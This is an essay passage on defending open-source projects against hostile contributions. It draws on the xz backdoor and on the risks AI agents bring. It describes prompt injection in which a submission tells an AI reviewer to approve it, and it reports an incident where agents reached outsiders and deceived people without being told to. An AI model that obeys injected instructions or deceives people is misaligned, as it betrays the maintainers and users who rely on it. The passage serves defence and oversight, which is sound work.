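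In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. No reviewer caught it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it about a month later when he investigated why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

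The attack resembles earning trust under adaptive replication in volunteer computing and then cheating. There, an attacker who does thousands of honest jobs can usually get only a small share of false results accepted. But a defence that only limits the share of bad contributions is unsuitable when a single one can do great damage, as in software, where one malicious release can outweigh two years of honest patches.

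AI agents would make such an attack easier to prepare. Jia Tan needed more than two years to build a reputation, but an agent could send competent patches to many projects at once and wait for one of them to offer it more access. GitHub is considering letting contributors bypass its limits automatically if they have an old account or one merged pull request. That seems a reasonable way to decide who may submit more often, but it would be poor evidence that a contributor's work needs less review.

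A project can let trusted contributors skip the queue and still require a second person to approve any change to the build scripts, tests or release process, whoever proposes it. Part of the xz backdoor was in the published package but not in the public source code. If a release is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the package from the source and get an identical file, so a mismatch would reveal such an addition. According to Stenberg's slides, curl's releases are reproducible, and the project bans files whose contents people can't read.

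### Running and reading strangers' work safely

Checking a contribution often means running it, so the project has to assume the code may be hostile. It should run the code on a virtual machine that contains nothing valuable, with limits on time and memory, and delete the machine afterwards. The machine should have no internet access beyond what the test needs. In the AISI incident, the agents reached outsiders through internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed, and none tried to break out of its isolated environment. AISI now plans to restrict network access by default and to monitor agents while they run.

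The test machine should also hold no credentials, such as passwords or keys for publishing software. Many projects use the same automatic system to test changes and to publish releases, which could put the publishing keys within reach of a stranger's code. It is safer to divide the work:

1. One machine, without any keys, runs the contribution and produces a test report.
2. A person reads the report and the change, and decides whether to accept it.
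3. A separate machine, which has the keys, builds the release from the accepted source. It never runs code from a pull request that is still waiting for approval.

The curl project applies part of this principle by giving its CI jobs permission to read the project's files but not to change them.

Text needs similar treatment if AI agents read it, because a submission might contain prompt injection, such as an instruction to approve it. The project can tell its AI reviewer to treat everything from contributors as data, but a language model receives the project's instructions and the contributor's text in the same form and may confuse them. The project should therefore design the system on the assumption that the reviewer will sometimes follow a contributor's instructions.

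A project can limit what a reviewing agent is able to do. An agent that reads submissions might only be allowed to choose a category from a fixed list and write a comment for a maintainer. If a malicious submission takes it over, the worst result is a wrong label or a misleading comment. An agent that can also merge code, read private messages or send email could do far more harm. The maintainer still has to treat the comment with caution, and must not pass it to a more powerful agent as instructions.

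Contributors' agents should also have only the permissions they need. An agent that submits experiments, for example, needs permission only to add files in one place. Each agent should have its own short-lived key, which the project can cancel without affecting anyone else. Separate keys take more work than one shared key, but they let the project tell which agent did what.

Some harmful contributions will get through, so the project also needs to be able to undo them. Version control makes this easy for text and code, as long as nobody can rewrite the history. The curl project forbids commands that overwrite its history and keeps a second copy on Codeberg, a different hosting site. A research project should also record which results depend on which, so that when it withdraws one, it can find the others that need checking.

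Undoing a change can't make a stolen password secret again or remove software from users' computers, and it can begin only after somebody notices the problem. The xz backdoor was in public releases for about five weeks before anyone noticed it. A delay between accepting a change and releasing it gives people time to notice problems, so a project might wait longest to release the changes that would be hardest to undo.

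### Who answers for an agent's work?

Banning an AI agent for bad behaviour has little effect, because its operator can start another copy under a new name. To be effective, a penalty has to fall on a person or organisation. A person who is banned, for example, loses their reputation and may lose a hobby.

A project can hold the person who runs an agent responsible for its contributions. Kubernetes, a large open-source project, lets contributors use AI but requires them to test and understand their changes and to answer reviewers' comments personally. De Icaza favours this kind of rule over a ban on AI. But the rule is hard to enforce when contributors and reviewers communicate only in writing. He describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, and a reviewer could easily mistake a good model's answers for the contributor's own understanding.

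The AISI incident shows why an identifiable operator matters even when the operator meant no harm. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of its security alert, traced what the agents had done, and worked with GitHub to notify users and remove what the model had left behind. If an anonymous person had been running the agent, the maintainer would have had nobody to contact. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the incident also shows that operators should answer for everything their agents do, including things they didn't ask for.

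Requiring real names would exclude people with good reasons for anonymity, and the Jia Tan case shows that an unverified name gives little protection. Instead, a sponsor can agree to answer for a contributor whose identity only the sponsor knows. The project could also ask for an identifiable person only when someone must answer for the contribution. Software that will run on other people's machines needs such a person because it may need repair long after the project accepts it, but an arrangement of spheres that a program can check exactly does not.

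If no such person exists, the maintainer who accepts the work becomes responsible for it. De Icaza accepts this responsibility for his own library, whose users trust him to decide what goes in, however the contributor produced it. A maintainer with that responsibility needs the right to refuse a contribution simply because they don't have time to understand it.
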